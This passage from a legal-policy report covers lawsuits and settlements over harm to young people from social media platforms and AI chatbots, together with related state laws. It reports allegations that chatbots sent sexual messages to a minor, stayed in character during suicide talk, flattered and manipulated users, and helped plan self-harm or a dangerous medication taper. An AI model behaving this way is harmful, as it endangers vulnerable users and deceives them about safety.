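No other private suit had produced a verdict by early November. The companies settled the first school district case, brought by Breathitt County, Kentucky, even though they had chosen it as the opening test case, according to the *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech's MDL Settlement* (2026). Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled first, and Meta had joined them by May 21. The terms are confidential.

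| Case | Scheduled trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | January 2026 | Snap and TikTok settled; $6 million verdict against Meta and Google |
| Breathitt County schools | June 2026 | All four companies settled |
| R.K.C., a Florida teenager | July 2026 | TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled; plaintiff then dropped the case against Meta |
| Kadence, 18, and Shawna, 16 | November 2026 | All four companies settled, Snap on the morning of opening statements |

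TikTok has settled every test case, and The Next Web's *TikTok settles October bellwether teen social media cases* described a confidential settlement as the cheaper risk. The companies may be settling cases they could have won. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that they have decent defences, especially on causation, but that these are hard to explain to jurors who dislike the companies.

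Galanter's account of repeat players would predict this. A company that settles each test case pays a modest sum and avoids another public verdict that lawyers could use to estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Eric Goldman, also a law professor, told Bansal that settling a bellwether leaves open the questions it was supposed to answer. The plaintiffs' firms still learn what the companies paid the firms' own clients, so they have more information than an ordinary one-time litigant would.

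Settling one case at a time will not clear either court's docket. If Kuhl held a trial every two months, 3,000 cases would take 500 years. The companies will eventually need a collective settlement, a ruling that ends the claims, or enough delay that plaintiffs give up.

### What New Mexico won

New Mexico sued Meta in state court, accusing the company of misleading the public about safety and exposing children to sexual predators. State investigators had gathered some of the evidence by posing as children on the platforms. On March 24, the day before the verdict for Kaley, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million.

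New Mexico's $375 million penalty is 89 times Meta's share of Kaley's award, mostly because the two cases relied on different types of law. The state's consumer protection statute allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, and New Mexico did not have to prove what had made any particular child ill. At the maximum rate, $375 million corresponds to 75,000 violations.

The same arithmetic could matter to AI developers. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for a missing safety report is $1 million, even if the model has 100 million users. An attorney general who could show that a developer misled each of those users about safety might recover far more under an ordinary consumer protection law.

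In a second phase, the judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. In early August he ordered the company to pay another $567 million to address the harm. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that he also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month and required warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta is challenging the judgments.

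### Meta's settlement with the states

A larger group of states had sued Meta in federal court in October 2023. They accused it of deceiving the public, designing features that encouraged compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Their case went to Gonzalez Rogers, alongside the private suits.

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, on August 18, 2026. They sought about $200 billion in penalties from Meta (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). Eight days later, Meta settled with 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment the same day (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026).

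Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, about 31 days of its 2025 revenue. About $5.3 billion of that depends on whether Google and TikTok accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments. If they do, Meta's restrictions on teenagers would also become stricter.

| Term | If rivals don't join | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for under-18s, across Facebook and Instagram | 2 hours | 1 hour |
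| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these limits | 5 years | 10 years |
| Meta's total payment | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit and the night-time block. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must also silence notifications overnight and during school hours, hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer teenagers a feed that an algorithm has not personalised. It must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and improve how it detects children's ages. The judgment also prohibits Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

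According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, the stricter terms would take effect even without rivals settling if laws imposed equivalent duties on them or if they complied voluntarily and this was verified. This gives state legislators a financial reason to regulate the rest of the industry, because their states would receive more money from Meta.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with access to its staff, data and internal documents. The auditor will report to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Attorneys general can ask the courts to enforce the terms, but parents cannot. The settlement gives private people no right to sue over a breach, as JURIST's *Meta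 agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains.

### Criticism of the deal

Child-safety and privacy groups object mainly that the personalised feed stays on by default. Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose the alternative, and few probably will. Litigation documents cited in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* show that fewer than 2% of users adopted some of Meta's optional safety tools, and that parents used Meta's controls to supervise fewer than 1% of its young American users. EPIC adds that the settlement still lets Meta collect the behavioural data it uses to keep people scrolling, and that much of it only makes Meta deliver protections it had already promised.

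The audits may also fail to measure whether compulsive use falls. In the discussion Hendrix published, Lawrence read the terms as a check on whether Meta installs the required features, and said nobody was clearly responsible for measuring compulsive use. But the auditor and the states have not yet agreed on a detailed work plan, and Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute said that nothing in the settlement prevents them from measuring harm as well. The public will see only summaries of the audits.

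Other critics think the settlement goes too far. Calvert lists their concerns, including that better age checks could threaten users' privacy and anonymity. Some also argue that the attorneys general obtained restrictions that legislators could not constitutionally impose. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families in technology cases, considers that a strength, because free speech challenges have defeated or delayed many state laws on children's online safety.

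Lawrence was more worried about competition. A new app could undo the industry-wide arrangement if it attracted 5 million teenage users who spent at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months. He thought this might help established companies by pressuring new ones to accept rules designed for a different business model. He called the deal a possible "Trojan horse" for industry self-regulation.

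Florida refused to join the settlement because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak. Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, objects that ending the trial also ended the public presentation of evidence about Meta's internal research and how its lawyers handled that research. The 1% in the title is the payment's approximate share of Meta's expected revenue over the decade.

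The settlement does not release the claims of individuals or school districts. The next federal school trial, for the Tucson district in Arizona, is due in January 2027. Plaintiffs can now argue that time limits are feasible because Meta has agreed to them. Meta may argue that a company that complies with a court-approved safety programme is not negligent. That would not be a complete defence, but it might persuade jurors.

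### Private pressure or state power?

Private suits might have caused the states' settlement by supplying evidence or by frightening Meta. But they did not prompt the attorneys general's investigation, which began before the families sued, and Kaley's verdict did not start the settlement talks. Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which Meta and the states filed, puts those talks at "more than two years", so they had begun by August 2024, at least 19 months before the verdict.

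The verdict could still have raised the price, because it showed Meta that jurors would accept the design theory and hold its internal documents against it. But a New Mexico jury had reached a verdict against Meta a day earlier and imposed a much larger sum, so the timing cannot separate the private case's effect from the public one's. The immediate pressure came from the states' trial, in which Zuckerberg would probably have had to testify again.

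Private lawyers probably contributed more through their groundwork than through the verdict. The parents in *Lemmon* had established the design argument before the states sued, and Gonzalez Rogers first applied Section 230 to the addiction claims in the private cases. One magistrate judge supervised discovery for both the private plaintiffs and the states, which made it easier to share evidence. The law firm Motley Rice helps lead the private plaintiffs in the federal proceeding and also represented New Mexico against Meta. The states can demand documents before suing, so they could have built a case without this help, but it would have cost them more.

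Comparing Google with Meta gives the best available evidence that state power matters. Google lost to Kaley too, but the multistate suit named only Meta, and by early November no reported settlement required YouTube to adopt limits like Meta's. The comparison is imperfect because the jury blamed Google less, and the evidence against YouTube may have been weaker. TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million. It also paid to avoid every private trial, but those confidential settlements have not produced any public commitment to change its app.

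States had several powers that Kaley lacked. They could claim penalties for thousands of violations without proving individual injuries, and enforce the federal children's privacy law, which private plaintiffs cannot sue under. They could also offer Meta a release from nearly every state's claims at once. Private plaintiffs can seek more than money. School districts also want the companies to fix the problem, and the class action over Facebook's face recognition changed its practices. But an individual plaintiff's lawyer must seek the best result for that client, who has little reason to accept less money to protect other people's children.

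The states' legal powers do not fully explain the result either. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Section 230 protected Meta from private claims over missing default time limits and night-time blocks, and she had applied it to some of the states' claims as well. The states might therefore have won billions at trial without obtaining the limits that Meta accepted. Meta agreed to them because the possible penalties were so large.

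The settlement money goes to the states, which can spend it on after-school programmes and youth mental health services, among other things. Teenagers who say the apps made them ill will receive compensation only if they win their own suits or the companies settle with them.

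## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths and injuries

Families have also sued AI developers over conversations with chatbots, using the design argument and several of the lawyers from the social media cases. They have an advantage over the social media plaintiffs because Section 230 protects a service from liability for what other people post, whereas a chatbot's developer supplies the system that writes the words. No lawsuit over a death or injury blamed on a chatbot had reached a verdict by early December 2026. The most similar verdict came in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

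### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent much of the previous ten months on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October. She alleged that he had become dependent on a bot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She said the bot sent him romantic and sexual messages and stayed in character when he talked about suicide. She blamed design choices such as human-like personalities and weak protections for children.

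Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where both men had worked before starting the company. They had returned to Google in August 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, which also bought out the start-up's investors.

In a motion quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the case to failed suits over music, films and video games. It argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive speech, that product liability law does not cover services or intangible ideas, and that it owed Sewell no legal duty.

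Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. She accepted that the company could assert its users' free speech rights but was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Tech Justice Law, a non-profit that represented Garcia, traces that reasoning to Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who questioned in a 2024 case whether the First Amendment protects algorithmic output without human intervention. Conway also kept Google and both founders as defendants.

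The ruling helped later plaintiffs, but it does not bind other courts. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she limited the product claims to defects in the app, excluding the ideas its characters expressed. A jury would have had to separate the harm caused by a missing age check from the harm caused by what the characters said. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open.

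Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on confidential terms. The two companies have since settled several more such suits (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, *AI Litigation Roundup*, 2026). As a result, no appeals court has ruled on Conway's reasoning.

### What Character.AI changed

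| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pop-up directing users who mention suicide to a helpline; notice after an hour of use | Garcia sued |
| December 2024 | Separate, more restricted model for under-18s | Two Texas families sued |
| March 2025 | Weekly activity emails for parents | Suits continuing; Texas attorney general investigating |
| November 2025 | Under-18s barred from open-ended chats | Federal inquiry into companion chatbots; new California chatbot law; Senate bill to ban such bots for minors |

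The suits very probably hastened the 2024 changes, although the company said it had been working on safety for months. The most important change, the ban on open-ended chats, also has the most possible causes. Character.AI announced it on October 29, 2025, one day after senators introduced their bill, and cited questions from regulators. But the senators and regulators were reacting partly to the families, and Garcia had testified at a Senate hearing that September. The families had won no money by then, so the suits probably influenced the company more through publicity than through the prospect of damages.

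### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. An injured person instead files a claim with the bankruptcy court, and may lose it by missing the deadline. The company's money goes first to lenders with collateral, then to the costs of the bankruptcy and certain debts such as recent wages and taxes. Injured people usually share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

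If lenders, lawyers and other priority creditors took $12 million of a $32 million sale, and the remaining claims totaled $200 million, each remaining creditor would receive 10 cents on the dollar. A family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. A lawyer working for 40% of the recovery, with a 30% chance of proving the claim, could expect $60,000, and few lawyers would take a contested death case for that amount.

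The sale can also let the buyer take the company's assets free of most earlier claims, under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. Character.AI says its service will keep running under the buyer. The new owner could therefore earn money from the same app while people injured by it seek compensation from the old company's remaining cash.

Families who settled earlier may also be at risk. They would normally become ordinary creditors for any unpaid balance, and a bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing. The settlements are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether either problem arose.

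Anyone who has not yet sued also faces a problem with evidence. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, and the company says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts and data. That protects children's privacy, but the same records may be a family's best proof, so the family's lawyers would need the old company to preserve them.

Bankruptcy generally still allows suits against co-defendants and some suits by state governments. The halt on lawsuits does not ordinarily cover co-defendants such as Google, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot cancel claims against third parties without the claimants' consent. But in Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own percentage of fault, so a rich co-defendant may not cover all the damages. State governments can continue suits that protect the public, though they cannot collect penalties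 outside the bankruptcy. Kentucky had sued Character.AI in January 2026.

Character.AI shows that a developer can become unable to pay damages after a few deaths, if its main investors and founders have already been paid. Shavell called this inability to pay the judgment-proof problem, and it usually comes up in discussions of catastrophes.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI has far more money than the family.

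The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. They also allege that the company compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, into about a week to launch it before a Google product. The testing allegation is the closest the injury suits come to enforcing a procedural safety duty. The Raines can offer the shortened tests as evidence of carelessness even if no law required more testing, but they must connect the missing tests to Adam's death. In an amended complaint, they added allegations of intentional misconduct to seek punitive damages.

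OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company said that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help and that he had bypassed its safeguards (Shafaq News, 2025, *Chatbot suicide suit*). It added that he had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and was taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*).

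The company also relied on its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm and require parental consent for minors. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Jurors may not like the terms-of-use argument, since OpenAI let a 16-year-old open an account without checking his age. Adam's medical history is a stronger defence because it offers another explanation for his death.

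### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

On November 6, 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that also represents many of the social media plaintiffs, filed seven suits against OpenAI in California courts. They allege that it released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and manipulative (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). Eight days later they asked to combine those suits with *Raine*. Five of the eight cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). Most of the others involved delusions or other psychological harm.

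Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the cases at the end of January 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists twelve cases in what became coordinated proceeding No. 5431. The order also paused discovery motions and challenges to the complaints until the state assigned a judge to manage the cases. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, a year after the Raines had sued. By December 1, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None had gone to trial by then. In late August, Ryan and colleagues had expected the first major rulings on AI product liability late in the year.

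The central legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service". If it is a product, the families can sue under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. In California, if they show that a design feature caused an injury, the manufacturer may also have to prove that the feature's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for negligence, but they must prove that OpenAI acted unreasonably. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Judge Kuhl reached that conclusion about the social media apps, but Conway reached the opposite one in *Garcia*.

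Product liability law also fits language models awkwardly. Courts usually ask whether the maker could have used a safer design, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 (quoted in *National Law Review*) that developers cannot explain precisely why a generative model chooses particular words. The families have tried to avoid this problem by pointing to features of ChatGPT that engineers deliberately chose, such as its memory of personal details, its imitation of empathy and its tendency to prolong conversations. A jury can understand a memory setting or a missing rule for ending a conversation without knowing how the model produces a sentence.

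Four of the first eight cases also claim negligence per se. All four rely on the California crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also relies on manslaughter. These laws fit the families' claims better than SB 53 would, because the legislature plainly meant them to protect people like those who died. But it would be hard to prove that anyone acted deliberately. The families would have to attribute a chatbot's messages to somebody's intention, perhaps by proving that executives knew what messages the model was sending suicidal users and left it unchanged.

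### Causation

A family must prove that OpenAI's wrongful conduct was a substantial factor in the death, the test Kaley met in the first social media trial. The wrongful part of the conduct must have made the difference, so a family that blames a missing warning must show that a warning would have changed what the user or the parents did, and one that blames a missing age check must show that a check would have kept the child away.

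Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can relieve earlier wrongdoers of responsibility. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decision, someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, but someone who was merely negligent is liable only if the distress left the person unable to resist the impulse. The allegations of intentional misconduct in *Raine* could therefore help the parents on causation as well as on punitive damages.

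OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent a suicidal man's death or refer him to a professional. The families can answer that they allege ChatGPT made the danger worse, which is different from failing to prevent a suicide. Even if they win, a jury can reduce the award by the share of fault it assigns to the user or other people.

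Suits by victims who weren't the chatbot's users are even harder to win, because the user's decision to attack comes between the chatbot and the victim. A widow sued OpenAI in Florida over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

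The families of victims in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026, may have an answer to that defence. Edelson (2026), the firm that filed the first seven suits, alleges that OpenAI's system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025. New complaints filed in September allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If discovery confirmed the allegations, the company could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable, but the families would still have to prove that the police would have acted in time.

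### What the chat logs can prove

These plaintiffs have chat logs, a kind of evidence Kaley lacked. Social media feeds change constantly and leave little record of what a child saw, while a chat log preserves the exact words and time of each message. It can show whether ChatGPT offered a helpline, whether the user mentioned his age, and whether he disguised a question as fiction. The log and OpenAI's internal flags together can also show what the company's systems had detected.

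Chat logs do not show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and each side can quote them selectively. A model may recommend professional help a hundred times and then give a dangerous answer, so the Raines' account and OpenAI's could both be accurate.

ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anybody. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Suicide kills about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide each year, and at that rate roughly 72,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide annually. A heavy user's death is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed. Stronger evidence has to come mainly from the content of the conversations and any change in the person's behaviour.

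The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, says that ChatGPT introduced the dark philosophical themes that came to preoccupy him before his death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports these claims, OpenAI will have difficulty offering the kind of alternative explanation it has offered in *Raine*. But a 15-year-old can hide distress from his family, and the absence of a diagnosis doesn't prove that he was well.

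Experts could test how a model responds to similar messages with and without a safeguard. OpenAI controls what they would need, including the exact model version, hidden instructions and stored memories that applied to each user. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so outsiders can no longer recreate those conditions with an ordinary account.

### Lawyers, evidence and delay

None of the families has to match OpenAI's legal budget alone. Tech Justice Law is a non-profit, and the commercial firms working on the cases typically take contingency fees. Edelson's firm shared in the fee from the Illinois case against Facebook. Rachel Lanier was appointed co-lead counsel in the California proceeding, which had 19 suits when the Lanier Law Firm announced her role (*Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*). The firm's founder, Mark Lanier,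 tried Kaley's case. These lawyers are repeat players in Galanter's sense, with money from earlier cases and experience suing large technology companies.

Coordinating the suits spreads their common costs, as in the social media cases, but over 33 suits instead of thousands. With the same fee and chance of winning, damages in each suit would have to be about $2.5 million to cover $10 million of shared work.

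OpenAI filed a brief in support of coordination, but the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. First County Bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines had sued first and had the most to lose from waiting. Schulman later warned all the plaintiffs' lawyers that he expected them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay", and said he would restructure their team if they did not (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

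OpenAI's lawyers at Mayer Brown also argued that a federal case over the same murder-suicide should give way to the California proceeding. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal case, partly because the risks that OpenAI knew about may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. OpenAI therefore has to defend similar claims in two court systems at once, which costs it money but also gives it two chances at a favourable ruling.

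Discovery can be painful for bereaved families. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. A defendant that argues something else caused the death has a legitimate reason to question friends and relatives, but such requests may discourage families from suing.

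Plaintiffs' access to chat logs varies. Adam's parents found his conversations on his phone. Adams's estate said that OpenAI had refused to provide the son's full chat history. Mathias Habib's relatives waited three months without information while Lebanese investigators examined his devices. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a ChatGPT user whom a woman had accused of stalking her, and to give her lawyers copies of his logs within days (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). She could ask for urgent relief because she was in immediate danger, whereas a family that sues after a death normally has to wait for ordinary discovery.

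Even when logs reach the court, the public may not see them. OpenAI filed Adam's transcripts under seal, so reporters could not check its description of them. Plaintiffs also ask for secrecy. Those suing xAI over its chatbot Grok asked the judge to close the courtroom for any argument that would identify them, according to KQED. Privacy is a good reason to seal a dead teenager's conversations, but sealing them means that other families, researchers and legislators learn less about how the chatbot failed.

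Arbitration clauses have had less effect than they did in *American Express*. OpenAI answered the Raines in court and supported coordination of the California suits, which is hard to reconcile with demanding private arbitration. As in the social media cases, the clauses are weak against minors, and relatives who sue over their own loss usually never agreed to the terms for that account. The clauses can still matter for adults who survive, and they mattered to one teenage Character.AI user's family. In September 2025 his mother told senators that the company had forced her into arbitration under a contract he had accepted at 15, and had argued that the contract capped her claim at $100. Character.AI denied having asserted that limit.

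### OpenAI's safety changes

OpenAI announced several changes after the Raines sued.

| Date | Change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Plans for better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services | Press coverage of Adam's death |
| September 29, 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts if a teenager may be in distress | Federal Trade Commission inquiry; Senate hearing |
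| October 2025 | Model update meant to respond better to distress, made with advice from more than 170 clinicians | Criticism of GPT-4o's sycophancy since April |
| January 2026 | Age prediction, which applies stricter settings to accounts that seem to belong to minors | State child-safety laws; plans to allow adult content |
| February 2026 | GPT-4o retired from ChatGPT | Newer models; few remaining users |

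The best evidence that the suit mattered is that OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines sued and announced the parental controls a week later, before the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry. The company could hardly have designed all of this in a week, so the suit probably sped up work already under way.

Age prediction also served a commercial purpose, because OpenAI wanted to relax its rules for adults. The link between the lawsuits and GPT-4o's retirement is weaker still. OpenAI first withdrew the model in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, and brought it back for paying users who missed it. When it finally retired the model, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Keeping a model at the centre of more than a dozen lawsuits would have been risky, but OpenAI had other reasons to drop it.

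All these changes were voluntary, and no court order stops OpenAI from reversing them. The Raines have asked for an injunction requiring age checks, parental controls and audits, but a settlement like Garcia's could leave out such terms.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, in the first state enforcement action over ChatGPT's safety. The state's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation (Rinkerman, 2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI therefore faces similar claims in nine states' courts as well as in proceeding No. 5431. California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack.

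The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Private plaintiffs have raised many of the same issues. In October a couple sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

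The parents in the epilepsy case must prove that the schedule killed their daughter, whereas the states, like New Mexico in its case against Meta, can generally win without proving what injured any one person. Florida and Arizona allow a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so if a court counted each of 100,000 misled parents as a violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. The states can also seek orders that cover every user within their borders, and arbitration clauses do not bind them.

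| | Families | State attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing to prove | The chatbot was a substantial factor in one person's injury | The company misled consumers or broke another state law |
| Money | Compensation and punitive damages | Civil penalties, and sometimes refunds for consumers |
| Who gets it | The family and its lawyers | Mostly the state |
| Changes to the product | Possible, but easily traded away in a settlement | A central aim of the suits |

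The states rely heavily on private evidence and insiders. Their complaints cite whistleblowers who said that OpenAI knew about dangers in its products and rushed out releases with too little testing. They also quote the company's admissions about the Hugging Face attack.

Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents. That claim comes closer than any of the families' suits to enforcing a duty to test carefully, because it does not depend on a particular user's death.

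## Laws and bills that let injured people sue AI developers

The families suing OpenAI rely on general injury law, so much of the argument is about whether a chatbot counts as a product. Bills in Congress and New Jersey would help plaintiffs by classifying chatbots as products. The European Union has already done this through legislation, which covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. California now gives people hurt by companion chatbots a specific right to sue.

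### California's companion chatbot law

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, two weeks after SB 53, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike SB 53, it relies on a private right of action and does not mention the attorney general.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has other uses, so the law may cover it, but the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to remain unclear how such laws apply to general-purpose systems (*Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*).

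The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and it must publish details of the protocol. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

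Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The injured person need not be a user, so a parent could sue over her own loss. The main advantage in a death case is recovering lawyers' fees, which ordinary injury law rarely allows.

The injury requirement makes SB 243 a weaker basis for large class actions than the Illinois biometric law, which lets people sue without any harm beyond the violation. A teenager who did not get a break reminder but came to no harm would probably have no claim. For someone who was harmed, the minimum award depends on how a court counts violations, which the law does not specify. A boy who talked to a chatbot for seven hours straight every day for 100 days should have received two reminders a day. If he received none and was harmed, he could claim a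 minimum of $200,000 with each missed reminder counted separately, or $1,000 with all of them counted as one violation.

A bereaved family would find the suicide protocol requirement harder to enforce. The duty is to maintain a protocol, so a company could argue that it complied even if the protocol failed in a particular conversation. The family would have a strong claim if the company had no protocol, but a weaker one if the protocol worked badly. Annual reports might help from July 2027, when companies must start telling the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. A very low number of referrals from an app with millions of users would suggest that its protocol was not working.

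No suit under SB 243 seems to have attracted public attention by early December 2026, although a claim could easily go unnoticed as one count in a longer complaint. The best-known deaths linked to chatbots happened before the law took effect, and California courts do not normally apply a new statute to earlier conduct.

California has already replaced SB 243's rules for minors. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law* that the act requires companies to either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. This closes a gap in SB 243, which let companies avoid the rules for minors by not finding out which users were minors. The new duties include risk assessments before release, independent audits and a crisis protocol for children, and most start on July 1, 2027.

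Families can sue over only some of these duties. According to a California Senate press release, they can sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, notices to parents, default protections and harmful outputs. The list leaves out the risk assessments and the audits, whose findings go to the attorney general. Families can thus enforce the duties whose breach can hurt a particular child, while the state enforces the more procedural ones. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

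### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, who now face different rules in each state. The full text is in the Congressional Record (2025).

The bill defines an AI system as a "covered product", which would stop developers from arguing that they sell a service. That argument is one of the main ways defendants have escaped product suits before trial, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). The definition covers almost any software that uses an algorithm to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would include credit-scoring formulas as well as chatbots.

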